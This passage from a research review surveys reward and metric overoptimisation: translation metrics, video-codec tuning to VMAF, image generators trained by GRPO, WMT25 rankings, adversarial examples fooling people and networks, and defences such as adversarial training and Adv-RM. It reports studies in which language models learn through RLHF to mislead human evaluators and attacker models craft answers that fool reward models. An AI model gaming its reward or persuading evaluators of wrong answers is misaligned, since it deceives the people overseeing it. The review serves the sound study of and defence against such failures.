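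Theory predicts that overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. Afrin and Shihab's limit grows with the square root of log K, so going from 20 candidates to 1,024 raises the part that depends on K by about half. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates and used COMET both to choose among them and to grade the results. After 128 candidates, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their possible gain, while the others kept improving. The paper acknowledges that gains measured this way may not carry over to other metrics. Some of the late improvement could come from finding more candidates that COMET overrates.

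### Image generators trained on preference scores

Developers of image generators train reward models on people's choices between pictures, then use GRPO to train the generators to score higher. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists the usual signs of trouble late in training: the score keeps rising while the images show visible artefacts, oversaturated colours and a monotonous style.

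*Pref-GRPO* (2025) compared two reward models. With HPSv2, a widely used preference model, the score was still rising when image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more gradually towards an unnatural dark style. *Pref-GRPO* attributes this to GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. HPSv2 gives the images in a group very similar scores, so the division turns tiny gaps into large advantages, and training reinforces whatever trivial feature caused the gaps. UnifiedReward's scores vary more, which fits the slower decline in image quality.

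The proposed remedy is to compare the pictures in pairs and reward each one for its wins. With this reward, the generator showed no such drift over long training. This agrees with Raina and colleagues' finding that added phrases affect judges that compare outputs less than judges that score each output alone. The result does not show that comparison removes the problem, because a judge that prefers saturated colours would still pick the more saturated of two otherwise equal pictures.

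*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term reward hacking only when people judge the pictures to be worse although their scores have risen. *GDRO* (2026) provides such evidence. Its user study compared pictures from the open image generator FLUX.1 with pictures from the same generator at several stages of GRPO training. Participants found that the trained versions produced worse pictures that matched their prompts less well, although their reward had gone up. UnifiedReward also detected the decline. It was a useful check here because it was not used in the training, whereas it misled training in *Pref-GRPO*, where it was the target.

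*HPSv3++* (2026) compared two copies of the Qwen-Image generator, trained with identical settings except that one used an older preference model as its reward and the other used a newer one. Twelve annotators compared the two copies' pictures for 100 prompts and preferred those from the copy trained on the newer model 77.5% of the time. A better reward model can evidently make a large difference, but the comparison did not include the original generator, so it doesn't show whether training on the older model had improved the pictures slightly or made them worse.

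Combining rewards works less well for images than the speech results might suggest. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for beauty, human preference and matching the prompt. All of them led to images full of artefacts, and combining several only partly reduced the problem. A sum of rewards does not penalise artefacts if none of the individual rewards does.

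### When more optimisation starts to hurt

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how optimising too far against a learned reward model degrades a language model's output. Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of ratings, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised text for the smaller models' scores, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and picked the one the smaller model scored highest.

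For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score is back where it started at d = e^(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far. In KL divergence, which is d squared, that is about 7.4 times the value at the peak. A developer who overshoots the peak by a modest amount therefore loses only part of the gain, but one who keeps going ends up with a worse model than the original, and the reward being optimised gives no sign of either.

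*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the formula on methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact equation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

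Both studies measured quality with a gold model instead of human ratings. If the gold model shares some of the smaller model's errors, its scores will keep rising after human ratings would have stopped, so the peak in quality as people judge it may come earlier than these curves suggest. The listeners who disliked the enhancer trained on DNSMOS and the viewers in *GDRO* confirm that such a decline happens, but neither experiment measured when it began.

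### What optimised outputs share with small perturbations

An adversarial perturbation has to stay close to a particular recording or picture, while a trained system can change everything about its output, as the hotel reviews show. What the system learns also applies to every later input. The KL penalty limits how unusual the output is for the system, but not how different it sounds or looks.

Training or selection can exploit a metric's error only if the system can produce an output that triggers it. An attacker can set every pixel separately, but a generator can make only a limited range of images, and selection can only choose among outputs the system already produces. This may be why training so often ends in broad, obvious faults such as a whine, garish colours or a stock sentence, while attacks produce fine patterns that people struggle to notice. Obvious faults also make the human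 evidence stronger, because it doesn't depend on proving that a change was inaudible.

De Oliveira and colleagues raised PESQ both by training a network and by directly adjusting each audio sample in six noisy clips. Direct adjustment raised PESQ from 1.91 to 3.76, about as high as the trained network had, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and DNSMOS from 2.63 to 2.08. The adjusted clips contained distortion and amplified noise instead of the network's high-pitched artefacts, so the two methods produced different kinds of recordings that PESQ overrates.

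Ordinary training searches for a metric's errors much less thoroughly than a deliberate attack does. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model on a reward model for three times as long as it took to reach its best quality. By their strict criterion, it fooled the reward model on only 1.3% of test prompts, compared with 100% for a model trained specifically to mislead the reward model. A high attack success rate therefore shows that a metric has serious errors that an attack can find, but not that a normal training run will find them quickly.

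Attack tests may still help a developer choose which metric to use as a training reward. Alavi and Williamson's black-box attacker fooled DNSMOS more than twice as often as UTMOS, and listeners in Berdoz and colleagues' study disliked the enhancer trained on DNSMOS much more than the one trained on UTMOS. Two predictors are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody has yet trained the same system on a range of predictors, had listeners rate the results, and compared those ratings with each predictor's attack success rate.

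## What contests, leaderboards and working systems show

Experimenters know which metric each system was trained or tuned on, but outsiders looking at contests and commercial products often see only that a metric and people disagree about which system is best. This section calls manipulation *shown* when there is direct evidence that someone optimised a system or its output for the metric, *plausible* when the scores fit such optimisation but nobody has documented it, and *absent* when another cause explains the disagreement. Manipulation in this sense need not involve deceit, because optimising for a metric can be open and within the rules.

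### Video encoders tuned to VMAF

VMAF is a learned, full-reference video metric that Netflix developed with the University of Southern California. It computes several hand-designed measures of motion and lost detail, then combines them with a model fitted to viewers' mean opinion scores. The model uses support vector regression, an older machine-learning method, rather than a neural network.

Some encoders, the programs that compress video, have settings that favour a particular metric. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) reports that the developers of the encoder libaom added one for VMAF. Altering the picture before compression reduced the data needed for the same VMAF score by 37.91%. Changing only how the encoder allocated data saved 4.69%, so most of the gain came from changing the picture rather than from more efficient compression. The developers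 optimised for the metric openly, and these figures don't show whether the video looked worse to viewers.

*Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) warned that entrants in codec comparisons could cheat by tuning for VMAF. Its colour and contrast changes raised VMAF without lowering SSIM. Siniukov and colleagues later used a genetic algorithm to tune such filters on 618 videos. The most effective filter, which boosts contrast separately in each region of the picture, raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%.

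Siniukov and colleagues also asked 114 people to compare the original and filtered versions of six videos. Viewers preferred the original in 58.3% of direct comparisons, although the filters had raised VMAF by 46% on average. They conclude that most versions looked much the same, but preferences varied by filter. Viewers liked a combination of brightness correction and sharpening least, and a tone-mapping filter best. A filter that raises VMAF can therefore also make a video more attractive, but the higher score is still misleading in a codec comparison meant to measure how faithfully an encoder preserves the original.

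Netflix responded with VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which is meant to exclude the benefit of such filters, and recommends it for evaluating codecs. Siniukov and colleagues still raised its score by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%. According to *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022), other researchers failed to change NEG scores with contrast and sharpening filters in one study, but a different procedure that included compression raised them.

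These filters make broad changes to contrast and sharpness, unlike the fine patterns that attackers compute from a neural metric's gradient. VMAF's weakness seems to come from how its features respond to contrast, which fits the view that metrics have several separate weaknesses.

Moscow State University's annual codec comparison ranks encoders by metric scores and by viewers' judgments. According to Streaming Media, only one codec in the 2019 edition produced vastly different results in the two tests. Tuning for the metric is a plausible cause, but developers who adjusted an encoder by eye could produce a similar gap.

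### A translation contest with two rankings

The annual contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) provides much better evidence, because in 2025 its organisers published automatic and human scores for the same systems. They evaluated 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers ran the rest, which were language models and online translation services.

The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined five judges for most language pairs. Three were metrics trained on human ratings: MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. The other two were the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded translations using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. For each judge, the organisers rescaled a system's average score x:

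z = (x − median) / (maximum − 25th percentile)

They then averaged the five values of z and rescaled the average so that the best system scores 1. Using the 25th percentile instead of the minimum keeps a few very bad systems from shrinking the differences between the good ones.

Before the human results came out, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that AutoRank might favour systems optimised for its metrics. AutoRank combines several metrics to limit this bias, but scores from different learned metrics are often highly correlated, and some participants had used one of its metrics, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward.

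Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, ranked first by AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also judged. People gave it the highest score of any system in only one of those 15, English to Korean, where its lead was not statistically significant. The table shows some of the other results. Human scores are out of 100, and the rankings exclude human translations.

| From English into | Shy's human score | Best system's human score | Shy's place by human score |
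|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2nd |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2nd |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4th |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5th |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7th |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | joint 12th |

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest that Shy's training may explain why it ranked lower in human evaluation than on automatic metrics. Its developers used GRPO with two rewards: scores from a larger version of xCOMET, and GEMBA grades from the language model DeepSeek V3. Neither was part of AutoRank, but both are closely related to judges that were. Several other systems also ranked lower in human evaluation, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

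Shy was therefore optimised for metrics. This optimisation may plausibly have caused the gap, but the contest could not confirm it because it included no version of Shy trained without those metric rewards. The result agrees with controlled studies in which translations were chosen using one metric and related metrics also overrated them.

The inflation was usually modest. In 13 of the 15 pairs, people placed Shy among the five best systems, so the metrics mostly exaggerated the lead of a good system. This is much milder than what happened in the laboratory run where training on BLEURT produced hotel reviews. Contest entrants can read their output before submitting it, so they would presumably not enter a system that had collapsed like that.

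### Which judges were misled

The preliminary ranking also lists each judge's scores separately. For English-to-Czech translation, the trained metric and the language-model judge disagreed sharply. Ranks in this table are among the 19 systems that people evaluated.

| System | Human score | GPT-4.1's grade | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 (1st) | 91.5 (1st) | 0.574 (8th) |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 (2nd) | 89.4 (3rd) | 0.639 (1st) |
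| Claude 4 | 79.6 (8th) | 83.0 (9th) | 0.522 (17th) |
| GemTrans | 73.2 (14th) | 81.8 (12th) | 0.596 (3rd) |
| Laniqo | 66.1 (17th) | 69.9 (19th) | 0.608 (2nd) |

Across all 19 systems, the rank correlation with the human scores is about 0.95 for GPT-4.1's grades, 0.80 for AutoRank and 0.40 for xCOMET. Choosing translations with xCOMET or a similar metric would produce Laniqo's position, but the scores alone make that explanation only plausible. The organisers list a single annotator for this language pair, so the human ranking may reflect one person's taste. But it is unlikely to be mostly noise, because GPT-4.1's grades independently give nearly the same order.

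In Egyptian Arabic, xCOMET tended to give higher scores to the systems that people rated lower. Its correlation with the human scores was about −0.56, compared with roughly 0.75 for GPT-4.1. Shy scored highest on xCOMET and 3.2 out of 100 with people, but this is weak evidence of manipulation because nine of the 18 systems that people judged scored below 4, including a commercial online service. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and that metrics which estimate quality without a reference would probably not detect this because their input usually doesn't specify the target language. The GEMBA-ESA prompt does specify it, which may be why GPT-4.1 did better.

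The wrong dialect is enough to explain Shy's low human score, but metric training may also have contributed. Command A scored 74.0 in human evaluation and 8.6 on AutoRank, where lower is better. CommandA-WMT, the version entered in the contest, did worse in human evaluation, with 34.6, but better on AutoRank, with 4.1. Rewarding a system with metrics that ignore dialect could cause this difference, but so could ordinary training on translations into standard Arabic.

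### Disagreement without manipulation

Metrics and people can disagree even when nobody has optimised for a metric, and unfamiliar material is one cause. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) tested translation metrics on chemistry texts, a domain their training had not covered. The metrics' agreement with people was 0.78 to 0.83, while people's agreement with one another was 0.96.

Faulty reference translations can also change a ranking. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems, then added errors to the human references and ranked the systems again. For five of the seven kinds of error, the order barely changed. But when the references contained the wrong names, chrF and BERTScore each reversed 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, and larger versions of xCOMET and MetricX reversed 2 or 3. References in the wrong language changed the learned metrics' rankings but hardly affected chrF's.

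Trained metrics also agreed only weakly with people across the 2025 contest. *In the Blind* (2026) compared rankings of 37 systems using Kendall's tau, which, like SRCC, ranges from −1 to 1. The average was 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. For individual passages, the three metrics matched people's preferences between two translations only 56 to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With agreement this weak, a system can easily rank higher with a metric than with people by chance. Tuning may partly explain the low figures, though, since some of the 37 systems had been optimised for these metrics or related ones.

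The human scores also contain errors. Agreement between annotators in the 2025 contest ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. A translation researcher who checked the Serbian results found that annotators marked some correct passages as errors. They also penalised several systems for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, with scores for such passages ranging from 10 to 90. When the researcher regraded 40 documents, Shy stayed near the top. Of two systems that annotators had penalised for their alphabet, UvA-MT did about as well as two systems with much higher official scores, while CUNI-SFT still came last.

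### Cases that nobody would see

The 2025 contest was much better at exposing overrated systems than underrated ones. The organisers could not have people judge every system, so they used AutoRank to select about 18 for each language pair. A system that the metrics overrated was likely to be selected, and human judges could then correct its position. But a system that the metrics badly underrated might not be selected, in which case its AutoRank position became its official result and the error went unrecorded.

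The organisers changed the rules for 2026. According to WMT26's *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026), people would judge all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, though the weakest systems in the unrestricted track might also be left out if there were too many entries. The organisers also decided not to release a preliminary automatic ranking. These changes remove much of the reward for raising an automatic score, but entrants can still use neural judges to build their systems.

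In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe an entry from Cohere whose lead developer also helps organise the contest. They did not use minimum Bayes risk decoding, but they used a language-model judge as a training reward. This step improved some scores, especially for how fully translations conveyed the meaning, but made translation worse in a few languages with little training data. They attribute the damage to the judge's weakness in those languages and repaired it with further training. The average GEMBA-ESA score fell only from 80.1 to 80.0 during the harmful step, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. The harm was measured with automatic scores, not human ratings, so the results would not reveal errors shared by the training judge and the evaluation judge.

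### Leaderboards and speech contests

Public chatbot leaderboards offer weaker evidence because many have no human ranking of the same entries. By 2024, their operators had introduced corrections for answer length and style, after finding that these influenced which answers language-model judges favoured. Zheng, Pang and colleagues note that such biases mostly arise unintentionally from training data but can still raise a model's win rate above what people would give it. Operators did not design the corrections to stop deliberate cheating, and AlpacaEval 2.0's length control did not stop the constant-answer experiment.

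On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard that Zheng, Pang and colleagues recorded before October 2024, the best community submission had a length-controlled win rate of 78.5%, 21 points above the best verified model. The difference could come from a better model, tuning to GPT-4's preferences, or cheating. Manipulation is plausible, but the win rates don't show which explanation is correct.

The clearest case of manipulation is in the REAL-TSE speech contest, whose organisers excluded a submission for altering its output to raise the predicted score. Attacks like this are easiest to spot when they raise the score implausibly high, as with Klement and colleagues' altered clips, which scored far above clean studio speech on DNSMOS. An entrant who used the same method but stopped just below the level of clean speech would have gained a useful lead with a believable score. The known cases may therefore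 come mostly from careless or openly declared optimisation, and their small number is weak evidence of how often contestants manipulate metrics.

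## Whether human judges are moved by the same changes

A metric that replaces human raters only has to do about as well as they do. Human ratings vary from person to person, and most people share some biases. If altering a picture distorts viewers' ratings as much as it distorts a metric's score, replacing the viewers with the metric loses no accuracy on that picture. A fair test therefore compares the metric with human raters on the same altered items.

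What counts as a mistake by human judges depends on the task. The only standard for sound and picture quality is people's perception, so a change that makes most listeners rate a clip higher has, by the usual definition, improved it. Raters can be wrong about a factual answer, however, because its correctness doesn't depend on their opinion.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that a language-model judge meant to agree with people should be corrected relative to human preferences, not in absolute terms. Human scores are imperfect, but *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that using language models' scores as the reference instead would be circular. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) makes a fair comparison and finds that individual people's ratings of the same item differed from a judge's about as much as they differed from one another. However, the study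 did not try to mislead the judge.

### Faint changes to photographs

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether attacks on image classifiers also affect people. They altered photographs to mislead ten convolutional networks at once, for example into labelling a cat as a dog. Each network first blurred the parts of the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, four times the limit in many attacks on image judges.

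Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels. As a control, they turned the attack's added pattern upside down, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. In each of three groups of pictures, 63% to 72% of participants were less accurate with the attack than with the control.

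This could mean only that the attack hid useful parts of the picture. In a stricter test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an altered picture of an aeroplane. More often than chance, they chose the label that the attack favoured, so the pattern did suggest a particular animal to them. Without a time limit, however, people generally recognised the altered pictures correctly.

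In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. About 100 people in each condition saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given category, such as a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither of the two categories being tested. For example, one version was altered towards a cat and the other towards a truck, and the question alternated between which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck.

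People's choices followed the attack about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest change, they followed it on 52% of trials in the cat-and-truck type of experiment. A network not used to build the attack followed it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is small and appears only when the picture's original content doesn't determine the answer. Participants rarely mislabelled an altered picture, even at 16/255.

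Earlier studies disagreed about whether people and networks see the same things in such images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate a network's label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and the small choice of labels, and found near-chance agreement after controlling for such factors. This objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, because both pictures in each pair came from the same photograph.

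Attacks built on networks trained to resist attack can affect people much more than attacks built on ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found small changes made this way that strongly disrupted or redirected what people saw. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes changes within a pixel limit of 8/255 that made both a model and most human observers see a house as a road. Many attacks on image metrics use a pixel limit instead of testing viewers. Such a limit is probably better evidence that human judgments stay the same when the metric under attack is ordinary than when it is robust.

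### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

The experiments so far concern networks that react strongly to changes people barely notice. Networks can also respond almost identically to inputs that people easily tell apart. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) looked for such cases by constructing *model metamers*, physically different inputs that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network.

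They started from random noise x′ and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where x is a natural picture or sound and f gives the activations at the chosen layer. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of two random natural examples matched each other, and if the network gave both the same label.

People then tried to recognise the metamers. For pictures, 21 or 22 participants per experiment chose among 16 categories, and for speech, 20 participants identified a spoken word from 793 options. Metamers matched at early layers resembled the originals and were easy to recognise. For all ten standard vision networks, recognition fell steadily at later layers and was near chance at the last ones. It also fell sharply for both hearing networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise. Networks trained without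 labels gave similar results.

Metamers are closely related to score-preserving attacks. In a metric that processes its input layer by layer, each layer depends only on the one before, so two inputs that match at one layer also match at every later layer and receive the same score. If one of them looks or sounds much worse, its score is wrong. Alfarra and colleagues in effect made metamers when they matched noise images to the Inception features of real photographs and obtained a nearly perfect FID.

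Feather and colleagues tested networks that recognise objects and words, not quality metrics. Recognition can benefit from discarding some details that affect quality, such as hiss, which doesn't change which word someone said. Quality metrics are trained to keep these details, but many start from networks trained for other tasks and may be insensitive to the same changes as those networks. LPIPS should be less vulnerable to this problem because it compares activations at several layers, and matching the early ones keeps an image close to the original.

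### Newer networks and a fairer comparison

The networks in the 2023 metamer study are now old, but later work has found the same weakness in some newer designs. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) included vision transformers and found that late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also found a sharp decline at late layers of standard networks. Both studies mainly used other networks as observers instead of testing people again. This is a reasonable substitute, because Feather and colleagues found that other networks' recognition of a metamer closely tracked people's.

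Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) did test people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using a method that resembles Wang and Simoncelli's competition between quality models. They took four classifiers trained to resist attack and searched an image generator for 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures by choosing between the two classifiers' labels, so ten people judged each picture. The researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures.

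| Used to predict one person's choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Majority of nine other people | 85.9% |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| A robust classifier not used to make the pictures (average of 17) | 67.3% |
| A robust classifier used to make the picture (range of four) | 48.6–51.3% |

The four classifiers in the last row had to average about 50% agreement with people, because the two being compared always gave opposite answers and so exactly one matched each person's choice. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. The 67.3% figure is better evidence of a general gap, because nobody had searched for those classifiers' mistakes. Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree with people noticeably more often.

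Tests on ordinary material can miss such a gap, as a hearing study shows. In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) used a standard hearing network and a robust one to predict activity in people's auditory cortex. The two networks predicted responses to natural sounds about equally well. The researchers then synthesised sounds for which the predictions differed and played them to six new people in a brain scanner. The robust network's predictions remained accurate, while the standard network's accuracy dropped to near zero. Two speech metrics could likewise look equally good on a validation set of natural recordings even if one were less robust.

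All these comparisons favour people in one respect. Researchers can use a network's gradient to find its worst mistakes, but they can't do that with a brain, so people face only attacks designed for something else. Feather and colleagues and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have blind spots of their own.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) begins to search for human blind spots more directly. A program alters a photograph along directions taken from a network's features, a person reports whether the change is visible, and the program uses each answer to choose the next picture. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones. This finding about differences that people miss doesn't contradict the metamer results, which concern differences that networks miss.

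### What persuades readers

Researchers have studied the biases of language-model judges far more than those of the people they replace. *Play Favorites* confirmed that these judges prefer longer answers and allowed for the possibility that people weigh length differently, but this does not establish how strongly people favour long answers.

Human and model judges can be compared more directly on formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred answers with headings, lists and similar markup to plain prose 57% of the time, while four of the five language-model judges did so 73 to 97% of the time. With only two annotators and 30 pairs of answers, the 57% could easily be due to chance. The most biased models clearly differ from these two people, but the least biased of the four may not.

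*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) provides stronger evidence of an error peculiar to machines. The study added markers to answers that should not affect their quality, including appeals to popular opinion and to authority. Three computer science graduates compared 250 pairs of original and altered answers on a scale where 3 meant equal quality. For the appeals to authority, their average ratings on four aspects of quality were between 2.96 and 3.04. The machine judge's scores fell by 0.79 points for appeals to authority and by 1.56 for appeals to popular opinion. However, the graduates saw both versions, which makes it easier to notice that only a marker has changed. Readers who see one answer at a time might be easier to sway.

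People are less reliable when they can't easily check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained to answer questions and write programs. Training with an imperfect reward taught the models to persuade human evaluators even when their output was wrong. In a comparison run where the reward depended only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect reward.

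The comparison run also shows how much evaluators rely on presentation. The question-answering model had learned to give correct answers but not to explain them convincingly, which led many evaluators to choose "unsure". But on the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better at judging when their own judgments were right.

Human raters cannot always catch metric hacking, because some changes that wrongly raise a metric's score can also persuade people. Listeners can easily hear a whine that a speech enhancer has added, but readers may rate a persuasive wrong answer as an improvement. For tasks where this can happen, researchers also need tests or known answers.

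### What averaging removes

As with neural judges, averaging human ratings reduces only the errors that differ between raters. If these errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, averaging five ratings reduces it to 0.45 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1. A bias that all raters share stays the same however many people take part.

Reznik and colleagues found that a majority of nine people predicted another person's choice better than a single person did, which shows the benefit of averaging out personal errors. But a majority vote can also magnify a shared bias. If each person independently followed an attack with a probability of 52%, as in the experiment with the smallest changes, a majority of 101 people would follow it about 66% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real pictures vary in how strongly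 they sway people. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly warn that a weak effect on individuals can be reliable across a population.

Repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a panel of people. A metric such as DNSMOS normally gives the same score each time, so averaging its runs has no effect. A language-model judge may vary between runs, and averaging reduces that random variation, but the systematic errors remain because every run uses the same trained network. This may be why a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably protect Qwen2.5-72B from empty answers. Nobody seems to have directly compared adding people to a panel with adding runs of one judge on the same manipulated items.

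Combining different models is more likely to cancel errors specific to each. The 17 robust classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, so many of their errors were not shared by all of them. Lukas and colleagues found that metamers matched to several convolutional networks at once remained recognisable even at late layers. An input that must match several networks can depend less on the peculiarities of any one. But combining ordinary transformers did not have this benefit.

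Models can also share errors that people don't make. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared the information that robust networks and the visual cortex of macaque monkeys use to tell objects apart. Networks with similar adversarial training had an average similarity of 0.69 to one another but only 0.27 to the monkeys' brains. If human vision is more like the monkeys' than the networks' in this respect, such networks could agree strongly on a judgment that people would reject.

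## Defence experiments and what they cost

A defence has to withstand attackers who know about it, because they can adapt their attack. For example, random cropping greatly weakened Wang, Pang and colleagues' attack on a model that judges images, but the attack regained most of its effect once it accounted for the cropping. The defended metric must also still match human judgements, and few experiments check both requirements thoroughly.

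### Adversarial training

The most common defence, adversarial training, adds attacked examples to the metric's training data. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average over training items of

max L(f(x + δ), y), with δ no larger than the budget

Here f(x + δ) is the metric's score for the attacked item, y is the correct score, and L is the error. An inner search finds the change δ that causes the largest error, and training then adjusts the metric's parameters θ to reduce that error. For a metric, y is uncertain because the attack may slightly lower the item's quality and nobody has rated the altered version.

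In 2022, Lin and colleagues retrained DNSMOS to resist attacks without using new ratings. They attacked 11,572 clips and trained a copy of DNSMOS to give each attacked clip the scores the original model had given it before the attack. They also trained the copy to keep its scores for unattacked clips close to the original model's. On attacked test clips, the average error in each of the three scores fell by more than half. However, Lin and colleagues built those test attacks on the original model and did not attack the retrained copy directly, so the result shows resistance only to transferred attacks.

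For images, *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) presents a full-reference metric that uses a small network to combine four hand-designed comparisons between a picture and its reference. It is trained with *anchors*, so attacked pictures don't need exact new ratings. Each training batch holds 16 pictures with similar human ratings, and eight stay unaltered as anchors. Training penalises the metric if an attacked picture scores higher than the nearest better-rated anchor or lower than the nearest worse-rated one.

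Gushchin and colleagues prove a limit on the metric's error. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, no score is wrong by more than 0.45 if the anchors' scores are accurate to within 0.1, every attacked picture has anchors within 0.25 of its rating on both sides, and no attacked picture passes an anchor by more than 0.1. The limit applies only to pictures and attacks that meet these conditions, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a new picture or a stronger attack.

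BiRQA was trained against a ten-step gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, then tested against seven other attacks at the same budget. The table shows how often BiRQA agreed with people about which of two damaged patches was closer to the original, where guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| FGSM | Gradients | 40.5% | 59.4% |
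| C&W | Gradients | 35.0% | 56.1% |
| AutoAttack | Gradients | 37.6% | 58.0% |
| FACPA | Gradients | 52.1% | 63.7% |
| Perceptual attack | Gradients | 46.2% | 61.0% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 57.1% | 69.0% |
| Parsimonious | Scores | 57.4% | 70.3% |

This test is much fairer than the one on DNSMOS, because a white-box attack uses the defended metric's own weights. The defence helped against every attack, but the strongest attacks still left BiRQA only 6 to 9 points above guessing. The defence only slightly reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures. In a separate test, the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.954 to 0.941, and training took 259 minutes instead of 105.

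### Retraining judges of text

Bukharin and colleagues' method for reward models, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write misleading answers. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − λ · R₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is usually greater than 1. The formula applies only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the first model rates highly and the second rejects. One leading reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and another to answers without punctuation. In tests on three such models, human annotators confirmed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 79 to 100% of pairs.

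Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to a reward model's training data to repair it, each ranking an ordinary answer above a misleading one. They retrained the model from scratch and then trained a new attacker against it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They therefore tested Adv-RM against newly trained attackers, but only of one kind. Adv-RM would also miss an answer that both reward models overrate, because a high R₂ score lowers the attacker's reward.

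Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps, as judged by other models, but their best performance rose only slightly. The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Accuracy on a standard set of answer pairs did not fall, but adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the trained language models worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the misleading answers are not very diverse.

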